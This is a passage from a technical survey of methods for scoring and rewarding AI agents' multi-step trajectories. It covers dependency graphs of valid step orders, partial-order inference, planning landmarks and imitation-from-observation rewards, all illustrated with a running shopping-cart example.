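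For each task, they select the part of the graph that contains the valid routes to the goal. A model then watches a video of the agent's run on a physical phone, locates each screen in the graph and gives each step one of four labels:

- **On path:** the step follows a valid route.
- **Stagnation:** the step causes no meaningful change.
- **Deviation:** the step leaves the valid routes or enters an unknown state.
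- **Recovery:** the step returns to a valid route.

Human experts checked 3,487 steps without seeing the automatic labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 for matching states, 0.80 for deviations and 0.77 for recoveries.

The accuracy of the labels depends on which valid routes the graph includes. If the graph for the shopping task contained only N P A O, the steps of P A N O would be labeled deviation, deviation, recovery and on path, giving a flawless run a deviation rate of 2/4. The run could still pass because GraceBench judges success separately, but using these labels as step rewards would penalize it.

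The results suggest that this matters in practice. Each task came with two instructions, one that described a route step by step and one that gave only the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.91% of tasks with either instruction. But when given only the goal, it completed 62.61% of the required transitions on average, down from 73.88% with the step-by-step route, and its deviation rate rose from 12.23% to 18.56%.

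The 62.61% is lower than the success rate, so some runs must have succeeded without completing all the required transitions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach the goal without following the whole reference route. They also found a deviation or a loop in 51.24% of successful runs, though some of these may be valid routes missing from the graph rather than real detours.

### Uniting or separating the wrong states

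Two screens can look identical even when the carts differ. Suppose the shop shows only the number of items in the cart, and the recordings are N P A O and P N A O. After the first step, both screens show one item. If the evaluator merges them into one state, that state allows both P and N next, so the graph accepts N N A O, which buys two notebooks and no pens.

Song and colleagues' rule doesn't clearly prevent this. Getting from a cart with a notebook to one with pens takes several actions, so the two screens should stay separate, but a model given only the screenshots can't distinguish the carts. The label has to include what happened earlier or what the agent would find by opening the cart.

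*Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* (2026), which is about agents' memory rather than their evaluation, describes each state by the results of the actions tried there. This would distinguish the two carts if someone had opened both, since one holds a notebook and the other pens. But a demonstrator who goes straight to the next product doesn't open the cart, so the demonstration doesn't record its contents.

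The opposite error is to separate states that are equivalent for the task. In the gift-note example, the cart page might list the notebook first in one recording and the pens first in the other. If the state label includes that order, the two paths no longer merge after two steps, and the graph again rejects N P A G O and P N G A O. A changed advertisement or clock can have the same effect if the evaluator compares raw screenshots.

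Ignoring more details prevents such splits but makes it more likely that different states are merged by mistake. Song and colleagues tell their model to ignore the time and recommended content. Zhang and colleagues leave prices, popularity counts and usernames out of the list of stable controls they use to help match screens. This makes sense for a news feed, but on a checkout page the total price may be the only visible difference between two carts. The right label therefore depends on the task, and anyone who checks the graph has to know which details matter.

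### Whether demonstrators vary their order enough

Orders that nobody recorded are missing even when the labels are perfect. Seven recordings may be enough for posting a comment, where most steps have a fixed order, but a task with four subgoals that can be done in any order needs at least 12 to cover every action. Demonstrators may also share habits, such as following the order of the instruction or, as Bu and colleagues observed, finishing everything in one app before switching to another.

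*MobiFlow* reports an average of 1.7 task-relevant elements per screen, based on several feasible trajectories for each task. Im and colleagues' annotators listed valid actions directly and found more, at 2.95 per step. The apps and tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people asked to list alternatives may well find some that demonstrators never use.

A graph that is missing valid paths may underestimate general models more than models specialised in graphical interfaces. In repeated runs of the same tasks, *MobiFlow* found that the specialised models mostly followed the same path, while general models such as GPT-5 took more varied ones. Including successful runs by different agents, as *AgentLens* does, can add more varied paths, but the evaluator first needs another way to confirm that those runs succeeded.

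An ordering that all the recorded runs happen to share can also look like a requirement. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) merges two to ten correct runs into a graph and identifies its dominators, the states that lie on every path through it. If the recordings are N P A O and N A P O, the state with only a notebook in the cart is a dominator. A check that required this state would wrongly reject P A N O, which never passes through it.

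*Automata from Agent Traces* points out more generally that correct examples alone can't identify the process that generated them. In the last example, no recording has P before N or O before A. Only P before N is valid, but the recordings don't show this. More varied recordings make mistakes about valid orders less likely, and inferring constraints between pairs of steps takes far fewer recordings than covering every state. In this example, N P A O and A P N O would show both orders of every pair of steps whose order is free.

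## Finding out which steps must come first

A score based on a dependency graph is only as good as the graph's constraints. An evaluator can get constraints from people who know the task, from the preconditions and outputs of the available actions, from statistics on successful trajectories, or from a language model. The errors tend to differ by source, and some that hardly matter when carrying out a task can be serious when scoring it.

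### What recorded orders can reveal

Successful trajectories are often the easiest evidence to collect, but they show only what worked. If the notebook goes into the cart before the pens in one recording and after them in another, the two steps can happen in either order. If the notebook always goes in first, that order may be a requirement or a habit. The recording N P A O shows each of its six pairs of steps in only one order. It therefore fits the true partial order, a strict sequence and every partial order in between, so a single demonstration can't show which steps must come first.

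Li and colleagues measure how much a set of trajectories reveals by its incomparable-pair coverage, the share of truly free pairs that appear in both orders. The shopping task has three free pairs. The trajectories N P A O and P A N O together cover only two of them, because P comes before A in both. Adding A P N O covers the third.

The smallest number of recordings that can give full coverage is the dimension of the partial order, which for four or more steps is at most half the number of steps, rounded down. For example, ten subgoals that can be done in any order, followed by a final step, need two recordings, one with the subgoals in some order and one with them reversed. A merged graph needs far more.

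If demonstrators pick their orders at random, the probability that k recordings all show N and P in the same order is 2^(1 − k), or about 6% for five recordings. Habits make this much more likely. If nine in ten demonstrators add the notebook first, ten recordings will all show that order 35% of the time.

Language models also tend to favor one order when several would work. Li and colleagues' benchmark, Cloud-IaC-6, has six tasks in which an agent sets up cloud servers. Each task has 5 to 12 actions and a dependency graph that cloud architects checked. Several language models produced 54 successful trajectories, between 7 and 10 per task. On the simplest task, every pair of actions that could go in either order appeared in both orders. On the other five, only 12.5% to 53.3% of such pairs did.

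Li and colleagues recommend mixing different models, sampling their answers with more randomness, and stopping when new trajectories reveal no new reversals. The pairs of steps that still appear in only one order may be real constraints, or the models may just tend to order them the same way. An evaluator with a live environment can check by running the steps in the opposite order. This works for technical requirements but not for rules like asking for consent, because the refund goes through in either order.

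Seeing two steps in both orders is also conclusive only if a single partial order describes the task. In the example with two separate orders from one cart, the sequences N H P F and P F N H show every pair of steps from different blocks in both orders. An evaluator who concluded that the steps in those pairs can go in either order would accept the invalid sequence N P H F.

### Inferring a hidden partial order

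The simplest way to use several trajectories is to keep every ordering constraint that none of them contradicts. But if two steps can go in either order and the trajectories show only one, this approach adds a false constraint, and a single logging error can remove a real one. Li and colleagues' method, BPOP (Bayesian Partial Order Planning), instead weighs many candidate partial orders by how well they explain the trajectories. It treats each trajectory as a linear extension of a hidden partial order (a sequence of all the steps that respects its constraints), with occasional errors.

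The model describes how an agent that follows a given partial order would choose its next step. Let S(a) be the number of remaining steps that must come after step a, and let r be the number of steps remaining. The probability that the agent takes step y next is

p(y) = (1 − ε) × (1 + S(y))^β / Σ (1 + S(a))^β + ε/r

The sum runs over the steps in the frontier. If y is outside the frontier, the first term is zero and only ε/r remains. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers steps that unlock more work, and ε is the probability that the agent slips and picks any remaining step at random. Multiplying these probabilities over a trajectory gives the trajectory's likelihood, which Li and colleagues call the frontier-softmax likelihood.

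BPOP avoids counting linear extensions, which is #P-complete, because its probabilities sum to 1 at every step, so their products sum to 1 over all complete orders. This requires assuming that agents prefer steps that unlock further work, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues describe this preference as a convenient bias, not a literal model of how agents decide.

The shopping task shows how the evidence accumulates. This table gives the likelihood of one, two and three trajectories under four candidate partial orders, with β = 1 and ε = 0.01:

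| Candidate | N P A O | With P A N O added | With A P N O added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.042 | 0.0017 | 0.00007 |
| N, P and A before O (true) | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.0045 |
| The same, plus P before A | 0.394 | 0.116 | 0.00014 |
| Strict sequence N, P, A, O | 0.981 | 0.000008 | Below 0.000000001 |

Under the true order, the agent first chooses among three steps and then between two, so the likelihood of N P A O is (0.99/3 + 0.01/4) × (0.99/2 + 0.01/3) × (0.99 + 0.01/2) × 1 = 0.165. The strict sequence leaves no choice and scores 0.981, so it leads by a factor of about six after the first trajectory. The second trajectory nearly rules out the strict sequence, since P and then A would both have to be slips. The candidate with the false constraint P before A now leads, because neither trajectory contradicts it. The true order takes the lead only after the third trajectory, in which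 A comes first.

BPOP combines this likelihood with a prior over partial orders. The prior gives each step a list of K numbers, and one step precedes another if its number is larger in every position. For the shopping task, K = 2 is enough, with N = (4, 2), P = (3, 3), A = (2, 4) and O = (1, 1). A sampling algorithm tries about a million small changes to these numbers and to K. The share of sampled partial orders in which x precedes y estimates the probability of that constraint. By default, BPOP keeps a constraint if its probability is at least 1/3, because any pair has three possibilities: x first, y first, or either order.

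### How well the inference works

Li and colleagues tested BPOP on Cloud-IaC-6 and on two scientific workflows with 22 and 41 tasks. To control coverage, they sampled extra valid orders from the true graphs. They scored the inferred edges by F1 after removing edges implied by others, so redundant edges didn't lower the score. They also measured feasibility, the share of observed trajectories consistent with the inferred partial order.

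At full coverage on Cloud-IaC-6, BPOP reached an edge F1 of 0.95. The best of the simpler methods, Heuristics Miner, which comes from the study of business processes, reached 0.60. Feasibility varied even more:

| Method | Feasibility at 60% coverage | Feasibility at 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BPOP | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Bayesian model that counts linear extensions | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Majority order of each pair | 0.67 | 0.22 |
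| Heuristics Miner | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Inductive Miner | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The majority rule gets worse as the evidence improves. If three trajectories put N before P and two put P before N, the steps can clearly go in either order, but the rule still requires N before P and rejects the two trajectories that put P first. Inductive Miner, another process-mining method, accepts every trajectory because it leaves out most constraints. A graph with no edges would also have a feasibility of 1, so feasibility means little without edge accuracy.

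With 95% coverage, BPOP's edge F1 was 0.91 on the smaller scientific workflow and 0.79 on the larger, compared with 0.43 and 0.38 for Heuristics Miner. The larger workflow has 576 free pairs, and 19 selected orders were enough to show 95% of them both ways. BPOP took two hours on the smaller workflow, while Li and colleagues projected that the Bayesian model that counts linear extensions would need more than 1,000 hours.

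These results depend heavily on coverage. On Cloud-IaC-6, with ε at 0.01, BPOP's edge F1 was 0.57 at 60% coverage, 0.65 at 80%, and 0.95 at 90%. The models' own trajectories covered less than 60% of free pairs in five of the six tasks. The high scores therefore show that BPOP can recover a graph from varied orders, but simply collecting successful runs will probably not provide that variety.

### Preconditions and landmarks

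An evaluator with a formal model of the actions can derive constraints without recordings. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011; first published in 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. If the shop sells only through the cart, "the notebook is in the cart" is a landmark of the shopping task. If the shop also has a "buy now" button, a plan can skip the cart, so the fact is not a landmark. A mandatory milestone is fair to every valid solution only if it is a landmark.

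They distinguish three kinds of ordering between facts L and L′:

- **Necessary:** L holds immediately before L′ whenever an action makes L′ true. An order can't exist unless something was in the cart just before.
- **Greedy necessary:** L holds immediately before L′ the first time L′ becomes true. The agent must type a password for its first login, but a saved session may be enough later.
- **Reasonable:** if the agent achieves L′ first, it has to undo L′ to achieve L and then achieve L′ again. Someone packing a parcel should put the notebook in before sealing the box.

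Every possible plan obeys the necessary and greedy necessary orderings, so it is safe to enforce them when scoring. Reasonable orderings are only advisory. For example, a person who seals the box too early can open it, add the notebook and seal it again, and the parcel is still correct. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, enforcing the reasonable orderings between goals would exclude every solution.

Deciding whether a fact is a landmark, or whether any of these orderings holds, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Deciding whether a planning task has a solution is equally hard. The two problems are closely related because showing that a fact is not a landmark means finding a plan that avoids it.

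Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They start from the goals and find the actions that could achieve each one earliest. Any precondition that all these actions share becomes a candidate landmark, ordered before the goal. They then repeat this for each candidate. To test a candidate, they remove every action that produces it and simplify the task so that facts, once true, stay true. If even this easier task has no solution, the candidate is a real landmark. The test takes polynomial time but can miss landmarks.

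Looking only at the earliest actions can introduce false constraints. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) gives an example in which a traveller can get from A to D through E, or take a longer route through B and C. The search considers only the short route, so it proposes E as a landmark, a place every traveller must pass through. The test then rejects E, but the paper notes that false candidates can still leave false orderings behind. Considering all actions that achieve a fact, not just the earliest, would yield only correct orderings, though fewer of them. This is better for an evaluator, because a planner can ignore a false ordering, but a scoring rule based on one would penalise every agent that took the longer route.

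Most software tools come without a formal model, but their inputs and outputs give some of the same information. In Cloud-IaC-6, creating a private network returns an identifier that the agent needs to create a switch, so the network must come first. But a step may have to come first even if later steps use none of its output. In Li and colleagues' list of inputs, starting a machine needs the identifiers of the switch and the security group but nothing from the call that authorises access, yet the architects' graph requires authorisation first. Similarly, the call that places an order in the shop may take no input from the call that changed the address.

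### Drafts from people and language models

People can supply constraints that neither recordings nor tool descriptions contain, such as the rule about consent. Writing these constraints by hand, as in ToolSandbox's milestones, takes a lot of work. *Pre-Act* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by having GPT-4 draft a graph of the milestones and their dependencies for a customer-service workflow. People then check and correct the graph, and the evaluator reuses it for every conversation in that workflow.

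The reviewers need to check especially for unnecessary constraints. Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CaT-BENCH*, asked language models whether one step of a recipe must come before another. The best model given no examples had an F1 of only 0.59, and the models were biased towards answering that the steps depend on each other. They may have inferred this from the order in which the recipe lists the steps, which is the same mistake as inferring constraints from a single demonstration. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, but a written procedure still lists steps in one order even when they could be done in any order.

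*DynSTEER* uses several drafts to filter out such mistakes. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the task, the list of tools and some information about the initial state, but no reference solution. It drafts six milestone graphs, with instructions to include only milestones that every valid solution must reach and only edges between steps that can't be swapped. A program discards drafts that name unknown tools, contain cycles or use outputs that don't exist. It then keeps each milestone and edge that appears in a strict majority of the remaining drafts (at least four of six).

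If all six drafts put N before O but only two put N before P, the program keeps N ≺ O and drops N ≺ P. But a majority vote can also make an unnecessary step mandatory. If four drafts look up a phone number in the contacts and two take it from an earlier message, the program requires the contact search, even though two drafts solve the task without it. Requiring all six drafts to agree would follow the definition of a landmark more closely, but a single faulty draft could then remove a real requirement.

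The compiled graphs had an F1 of 82.9% for the tools they named when compared with the expert graphs for 509 ToolSandbox scenarios. Recall was 75.3% for minefields, the events that must not happen. Structural similarity, based on how many changes turn one graph into the other, was 0.789. None of these figures measures the accuracy of the edges alone, so they don't show how many ordering constraints were wrong. The expert graphs also require some steps that an agent can validly skip, so some of the differences may not be errors.

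*DynSTEER* also separates models more clearly than an evaluation of whole trajectories. Its measure of separation combines the spread of the models' average scores with the share of model pairs that differ by more than one point. On ToolSandbox, separation was 0.0500, which is 85% higher than for whole trajectories. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, it was 0.0857, which is 164% higher. An evaluator that wrongly penalises some models also spreads the scores, so wider separation is not evidence that the constraints are correct. Most of the gain came from stopping runs early when they looked hopeless. On a sample of 100 ToolSandbox scenarios, separation was 0.0228 for whole trajectories, 0.0286 for *DynSTEER* without early stopping, and 0.0528 with it.

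Stopping early saved 17.74% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox, but it makes a wrong constraint more harmful. One rule stops a run when the agent makes no progress towards any available milestone for 16 observations, so it could stop an agent on a valid path that the graph lacks. Another rule, for low quality, fired in a run that went on to reach every required milestone after several failed calls.

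In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected model judgements on a much larger scale, for a library of 50,011 tools. They first selected pairs of tools whose descriptions and data formats seemed compatible. Three language models then voted on whether one tool depends on the other, and a fourth broke ties. The resulting graph, based on more than 3.3 million judgements, had 43,087 hard edges, where one tool needs a value or state that the other produces, and 104,416 soft edges, where an order is common but not mandatory. Treating the soft edges as requirements too would have more than tripled the number of constraints.

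Before acting, the agent declares which tools it will use and how they depend on one another. To earn full credit for the plan in the training reward, it must declare and follow every hard edge between those tools, while soft edges are optional. Hard edges apply only if the agent declares both tools, so an agent that already has a phone number isn't penalised for skipping the contact search. But the labels are fixed for each pair of tools, whatever the task. If the agent looks up one person's number and messages someone else whose number it already knows, a hard edge between the two tools would force the search to come first even though the message doesn't depend on it.

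Removing the whole reward for planning and execution lowered success from 49.66% to 44.56% on ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, and by three of 50 tasks on the smaller API-Bank. Yue and colleagues suggest that without this reward, agents make dependent calls before their inputs are ready. The comparison doesn't show how much the split into hard and soft edges contributed.

### Extra and missing constraints

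Li and colleagues infer partial orders so that a program can execute them. The program carries out the steps in the frontier, in parallel where possible, and can run without calling a language model at every step. An extra constraint only slows execution, because steps that could run together run one after the other, but a missing constraint can make the whole task fail. In one run, the program tried to authorise access through a security group that didn't exist yet, got an error and stopped.

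They therefore prefer extra constraints. On the larger scientific workflow, BPOP inferred 44 of the 48 true edges and added 20 false ones, which they consider the safer kind of error.

Errors in the graph have different consequences when the same graph scores another agent's trajectory. A program executing the task needs only one valid order, so it still works if the graph forbids the others. A scorer has to accept whichever valid order the agent chose. Adding P ≺ A to the shopping task makes the scorer reject three of the six valid orders, and leaving out P ≺ O makes it accept two invalid ones, N A O P and A N O P.

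| Error in the graph | When executing the task | When scoring or rewarding an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra constraint | Slower, but still correct | False negatives |
| Missing constraint | Steps run too early and may fail | False positives |

BPOP's feasibility at full coverage is 0.85. An executor can still complete the task with such a graph, but a scorer would reject 15% of the correct trajectories, even though those trajectories were in BPOP's input.

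The threshold for keeping a constraint should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a constraint is real with probability p, leaving out a real one does harm m, and including a false one does harm e. Including it is worthwhile if p × m exceeds (1 − p) × e, so p must be greater than e/(e + m). BPOP's default of 1/3 is right when a missing constraint is twice as harmful as an extra one, but the threshold should be 2/3 if the extra one is twice as harmful.

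How much a missing constraint matters also depends on what else the evaluator checks. A check of the final state will detect that the pens never arrived, whether or not the graph contains P ≺ O, but it won't detect a refund issued before the customer agreed. For constraints whose violation doesn't show in the final state, it therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for inclusion, or to have a person read the policy and write them in.

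## Rewarding arrival at states seen in a demonstration

An evaluator that can inspect the environment's state may not need ordering constraints. It can give the agent credit for reaching the states that the demonstrator reached, whatever actions led there. Adding the notebook to the cart from a wish list earns the same reward as adding it from the product page, because the cart ends up the same. The demonstration doesn't have to record actions, so a video can be enough.

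An evaluator that ignores actions can still be sensitive to their order. An agent that adds the pens first passes through states that the demonstrator never visited. Whether it loses credit depends on whether the evaluator compares complete states or the separate facts within them.

### Imitation from observation

The idea comes from robotics and game playing, where researchers call it imitation from observation. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal and Mehta, 2025) defines it as imitation in which the learner knows the states an expert visited but not the actions the expert took. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) traces the problem to work from 2002. The main motivation is that videos show what happened but not the commands that caused it.

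*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) defines success as having the same effect on the environment as the demonstrator, even if the actions differ. Its training signal therefore depends on pairs of successive states rather than state-action pairs. According to *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), most early methods turned the observations into a reward and then used reinforcement learning.

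Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, rewarded an agent for reaching states seen in videos of three Atari games in which players rarely score. Without the videos, the agent scored nothing in two of the games. The videos differ from the agent's screen in colour, size and resolution, so comparing pixels works badly. Instead, they trained a neural network to turn each frame into a vector. The network learned by predicting the time between two frames, or between a frame and a piece of the soundtrack.

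They then placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of a single video. The agent earned 0.5 whenever the similarity between its current frame and a checkpoint, measured on these vectors, exceeded a threshold. This reward alone was enough to beat the average human player:

| Game | Average human | Video reward only | Video reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
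| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,812 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,212 | 98,763 |

The agent had to collect the checkpoints in what Aytar and colleagues call soft order. After each checkpoint, only the next one or the one after that could earn a reward. The agent could therefore skip one checkpoint at a time, but it could not go back for one it had missed. A NeurIPS reviewer assumed this rule was meant to stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Rewarding each checkpoint only once would also prevent that, without imposing an order.

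### Why matching whole states still depends on order

Whole-state match gives credit only if the agent's complete state equals a demonstrated one. After the start, the reference N P A O passes through four states:

1. The notebook is in the cart.
2. The notebook and pens are in the cart.
3. Both items are in the cart and the new address is set.
4. The cart is empty, and the shop has an order for both items to the new address.

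After its first two steps, P A N O has only pens in the cart, which never happens in the demonstration. It joins the demonstrated states at the third one, so it meets only 2 of the 4. This table also shows what happens if the evaluator adds the soft-order rule:

| Trajectory | Valid | Demonstrated states met | Met in soft order |
|---|---|---|---|
| N P A O (reference) | Yes | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| N A P O | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
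| P A N O | Yes | 2/4 | 0/4 |
| N P A (no order placed) | No | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| N P O A | No | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| N O P A | No | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Whole-state match ranks P A N O above N O P A, which position-by-position matching couldn't do. But P A N O only ties with N P O A, which sends everything to the old address, and it scores lower than an agent that never places the order.

Under soft order, P A N O earns nothing. When it reaches the third state, it has collected neither of the first two, so only those two can earn a reward. A similarity threshold like the one Aytar and colleagues used might, by chance, accept some states that merely resemble a checkpoint. Soft order does less harm in a game where the player must fetch a key before opening a door, since the order there is mostly fixed.

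The problem gets worse with more free subgoals. When an agent that picks a valid order at random has completed k of n free subgoals, it is in one of C(n, k) equally likely progress states, and the demonstrator visited only one of them. The expected number of demonstrated states it meets strictly between the start and the completion of all n subgoals is therefore the sum of 1/C(n, k) for k from 1 to n − 1:

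- For three free subgoals, 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 of 2 states.
- For five, 1/5 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.6 of 4 states.
- For ten, about 0.27 of 9 states.

The agent always reaches the last two states, the one where all the free subgoals are done and the one where the final step is done too. Its average score is therefore 67% with three free subgoals and 43% with five. That is better than position-by-position matching of actions (50% and 33%) but worse than in-order matching (75% and 63%).

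*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* compares pairs of successive states, which is stricter still. P A N O shares only one of the reference's four transitions, the one from the full cart to the completed order, so an exact comparison of transitions would give it a score of 1/4, the same as comparing actions by position.

Order no longer matters if the evaluator compares only the final state. *State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents this way, although its targets come from random exploration rather than demonstrations. The agent receives a target observation and, whatever route it takes, earns a reward of 1 if its own observation matches the target's text exactly, apart from formatting.

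Lei and colleagues used this as preparation for ordinary training on tasks written by people. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a small Qwen3-4B model reached 92.0% success with the preparation and 86.1% without it. On ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments, it reached 55.5% with the preparation and 49.6% without it. The method gives no reward for intermediate steps. It also assumes that two states with the same observation are equivalent for the task, which would not hold if the agent saw only part of the shop.

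### Checking each fact separately

Fact-by-fact match gives credit for each required fact about the state, whatever else is true at the time. For the shopping task, the evaluator could require four facts:

- The notebook is in the cart.
- The pens are in the cart.
- The new address is set.
- The shop has an order for both items to the new address.

N, P and A can come in any order, and each makes one of the first three facts true. Every valid order therefore makes all four facts true at some point, so P A N O scores 4/4.

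If the evaluator checked all four facts only at the end, even the reference would score 2/4, because placing the order empties the cart and makes facts such as "the notebook is in the cart" false. One solution is to record every fact that has been true. Another is to restate the facts about the items, so that the notebook counts if it is in the cart or in an order to the new address.

| Trajectory | Original facts, checked at the end | Original facts, remembered | Restated facts, checked at the end |
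|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six valid orders | 2/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| N P A (no order placed) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| N O P A | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| N P O A | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Both solutions give full marks to all six valid orders and to none of the failures. Remembering facts is simpler, but the agent keeps credit for work it later undoes, as with CRAB's checkpoints. With the restated facts, the agent loses that credit, and the ranking of failures is more sensible because an item already on its way to the old address no longer counts. But to write the restated facts, the evaluator has to know which later step uses up the notebook.

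The facts must also be independent of one another. An evaluator might extract them automatically by listing everything that changed during the demonstration, including the cart total. If the notebook costs $8 and the pens cost $5, the total in the demonstration goes from $0 to $8 to $13. If an agent adds the pens first, the total goes from $0 to $5 to $13, so "the total is $8" is never true. Requiring that fact would bring back the dependence on order, because it describes a combination of subgoals rather than a single one.

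*From History to State* (2026) describes a training method for language-model agents that uses something close to fact-by-fact match. A program tracks a few fields of the state, and fixed rules reward changes that bring the task closer to completion and penalise actions that block or undo progress. A language model drafts the rules and people check them, so no model has to judge the agent's runs during training.

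Fact-by-fact match still can't detect a refund issued before the customer agreed, so an evaluator has to check required orders like that one separately.

### Comparing trajectories as collections of states

Other methods compare how often each state occurs in the two trajectories, not when it occurs. They treat a trajectory of T states as a distribution that gives each state a weight of 1/T. Optimal transport measures the difference between two such distributions as the lowest cost of turning one into the other. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, set out the usual version for robots that learn from videos. Let c(i, j) be the dissimilarity between the agent's frame i and the demonstrator's frame j. The evaluator chooses weights μ(i, j) that minimise

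total cost = Σ c(i, j) × μ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of frames, and each frame's weights must add up to 1/T. The reward for the agent's step i is the negative of that step's share of the cost.

This calculation does not depend on time. If the agent visits the demonstrated states in reverse, the evaluator can still pair each state with its identical counterpart, so the cost is zero and every step earns the maximum reward. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this with an agent that should move clockwise around a grid but earns the same reward for moving counter-clockwise through the same cells.

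Commuting subgoals need a reward that ignores the order of subgoals, which is different from ignoring the order of states. Suppose a robot has to inspect three rooms in any order, and each frame shows only the room it is in. Visiting the rooms in a different order produces the same frames in a different order, so transport correctly gives full reward. In the shop, each state also records what the agent has done before, so changing the order of the subgoals produces different states, which transport penalises.

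The penalty can be large enough to give a failed run more reward than a successful one. Suppose the dissimilarity of two states is the number of the four original facts on which they differ. The minimum-cost pairing for P A N O then has a cost of 1. An agent that does N, P and A and then only looks at the cart matches the first three demonstrated states exactly. Its last state differs from the completed order in three facts, so its cost is 3/4. Transport therefore gives this agent a higher total reward than P A N O, although the agent never places the order.

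Fu and colleagues saw the lack of order as a weakness because their tasks have a required order. Their method, TemporalOT, matches only frames at nearly the same time step and compares short sequences of frames instead of single ones. They tested it on nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, with two demonstration videos per task. Average success was 61.1%, compared with 35.5% for the better of two versions of ordinary transport. But the time restriction assumes that the agent moves at about the same speed as the demonstrator.

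They also point out that the transport reward for a step depends on the whole trajectory. Two agents that begin with identical actions can receive different rewards for those actions if the agents act differently later. This makes training less stable, because the same action in the same state doesn't always receive the same reward.

### Why order can be useful information

A single frame may not show how far the agent has progressed. *PACE* (2026), a method for robots that follow a demonstration, notes that matching individual frames becomes ambiguous when similar-looking states recur. For instance, the shop's cart page is empty both before the first step and after the order is placed.

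*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how far apart in time two frames of a demonstration are, then rewards the agent for the predicted progress between its successive frames. In one example, a robot's hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps before the goal, and when it withdraws, one step before the goal, so the model can only predict the average, 2.5 steps. Giving the model several recent frames would solve this, because they show which way the hand is moving.

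Another solution is to match the two sequences in order. Dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, pairs the first frame of one sequence with the first frame of the other and the last with the last, and the pairing never moves backwards in time. An agent that visits the states in reverse then gets a lower reward. Because the method can pair one demonstrated frame with any number of the agent's frames, the agent can also be faster or slower than the demonstrator.

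This flexibility permits stalling. If the agent puts both items in the cart and then waits, every waiting frame matches the second demonstrated state perfectly, so the agent incurs no penalty for waiting, however long. Only the last frame has to be paired with the states that the agent never reached. In an example from Huey and colleagues, an agent that stays at the second subgoal receives as much reward as one that completes every subgoal.

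### Rewarding ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), measures whether the agent has covered all the demonstrated states in the right order. It uses three quantities:

- **Match:** P(t, j) = exp(−λ × d), where d is the distance between the agent's state at time t and demonstrated state j, and λ sets how quickly credit falls with distance. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one.
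- **Coverage:** C(t, j) estimates the probability that by time t the agent has covered demonstrated states 1 to j in order. It is the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j). For the first demonstrated state, it is the best match so far.
- **Reward:** at time t, the agent earns the coverage of all demonstrated states except the last, multiplied by its current match with the last one.

The first option in the coverage rule keeps credit the agent has already earned. The second gives credit for reaching state j only to the extent that the agent has covered the states before it. The reward uses the current match with the last state, so the agent has to stay in that state to keep earning reward.

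In the shopping task, suppose that P(t, j) is 1 when two states are identical and 0.1 otherwise. This table follows the reference and then P A N O, step by step:

| Trajectory and step | Coverage of state 1 | Of states 1–2 | Of states 1–3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N P A O: after N | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| N P A O: after P | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| N P A O: after A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| N P A O: after O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
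| P A N O: after P | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| P A N O: after A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| P A N O: after N | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| P A N O: after O | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After its third step, P A N O matches the third demonstrated state perfectly, but it has covered the first two only to a degree of 0.01, so its coverage can't exceed 0.01. Its final reward is one hundredth of the reference's, even though the customer gets the same order.

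ORCA is therefore unsuitable for commuting subgoals, for the same reason that it suits fixed sequences. With these numbers, P A N O earns 0.011. N P O A, which sends both items to the old address, earns 0.031, and an agent that does N P A and then waits for one step earns 0.211. Huey and colleagues intend ORCA only for tasks whose subgoals must follow the demonstrated order, such as assembling parts. Applying it to a task with commuting subgoals would teach the agent to copy the demonstrator's order.

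ORCA performs well on fixed sequences. Huey and colleagues tested it on ten Meta-world tasks with one video each, after speeding up the last four-fifths of each video by five to ten times. They measured each agent's return as a fraction of an expert's. Finishing earlier and staying successful both raise the return. They also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four positions without falling.

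| Reward | Meta-world, video with altered speed | Meta-world, original video | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.10 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.67 |
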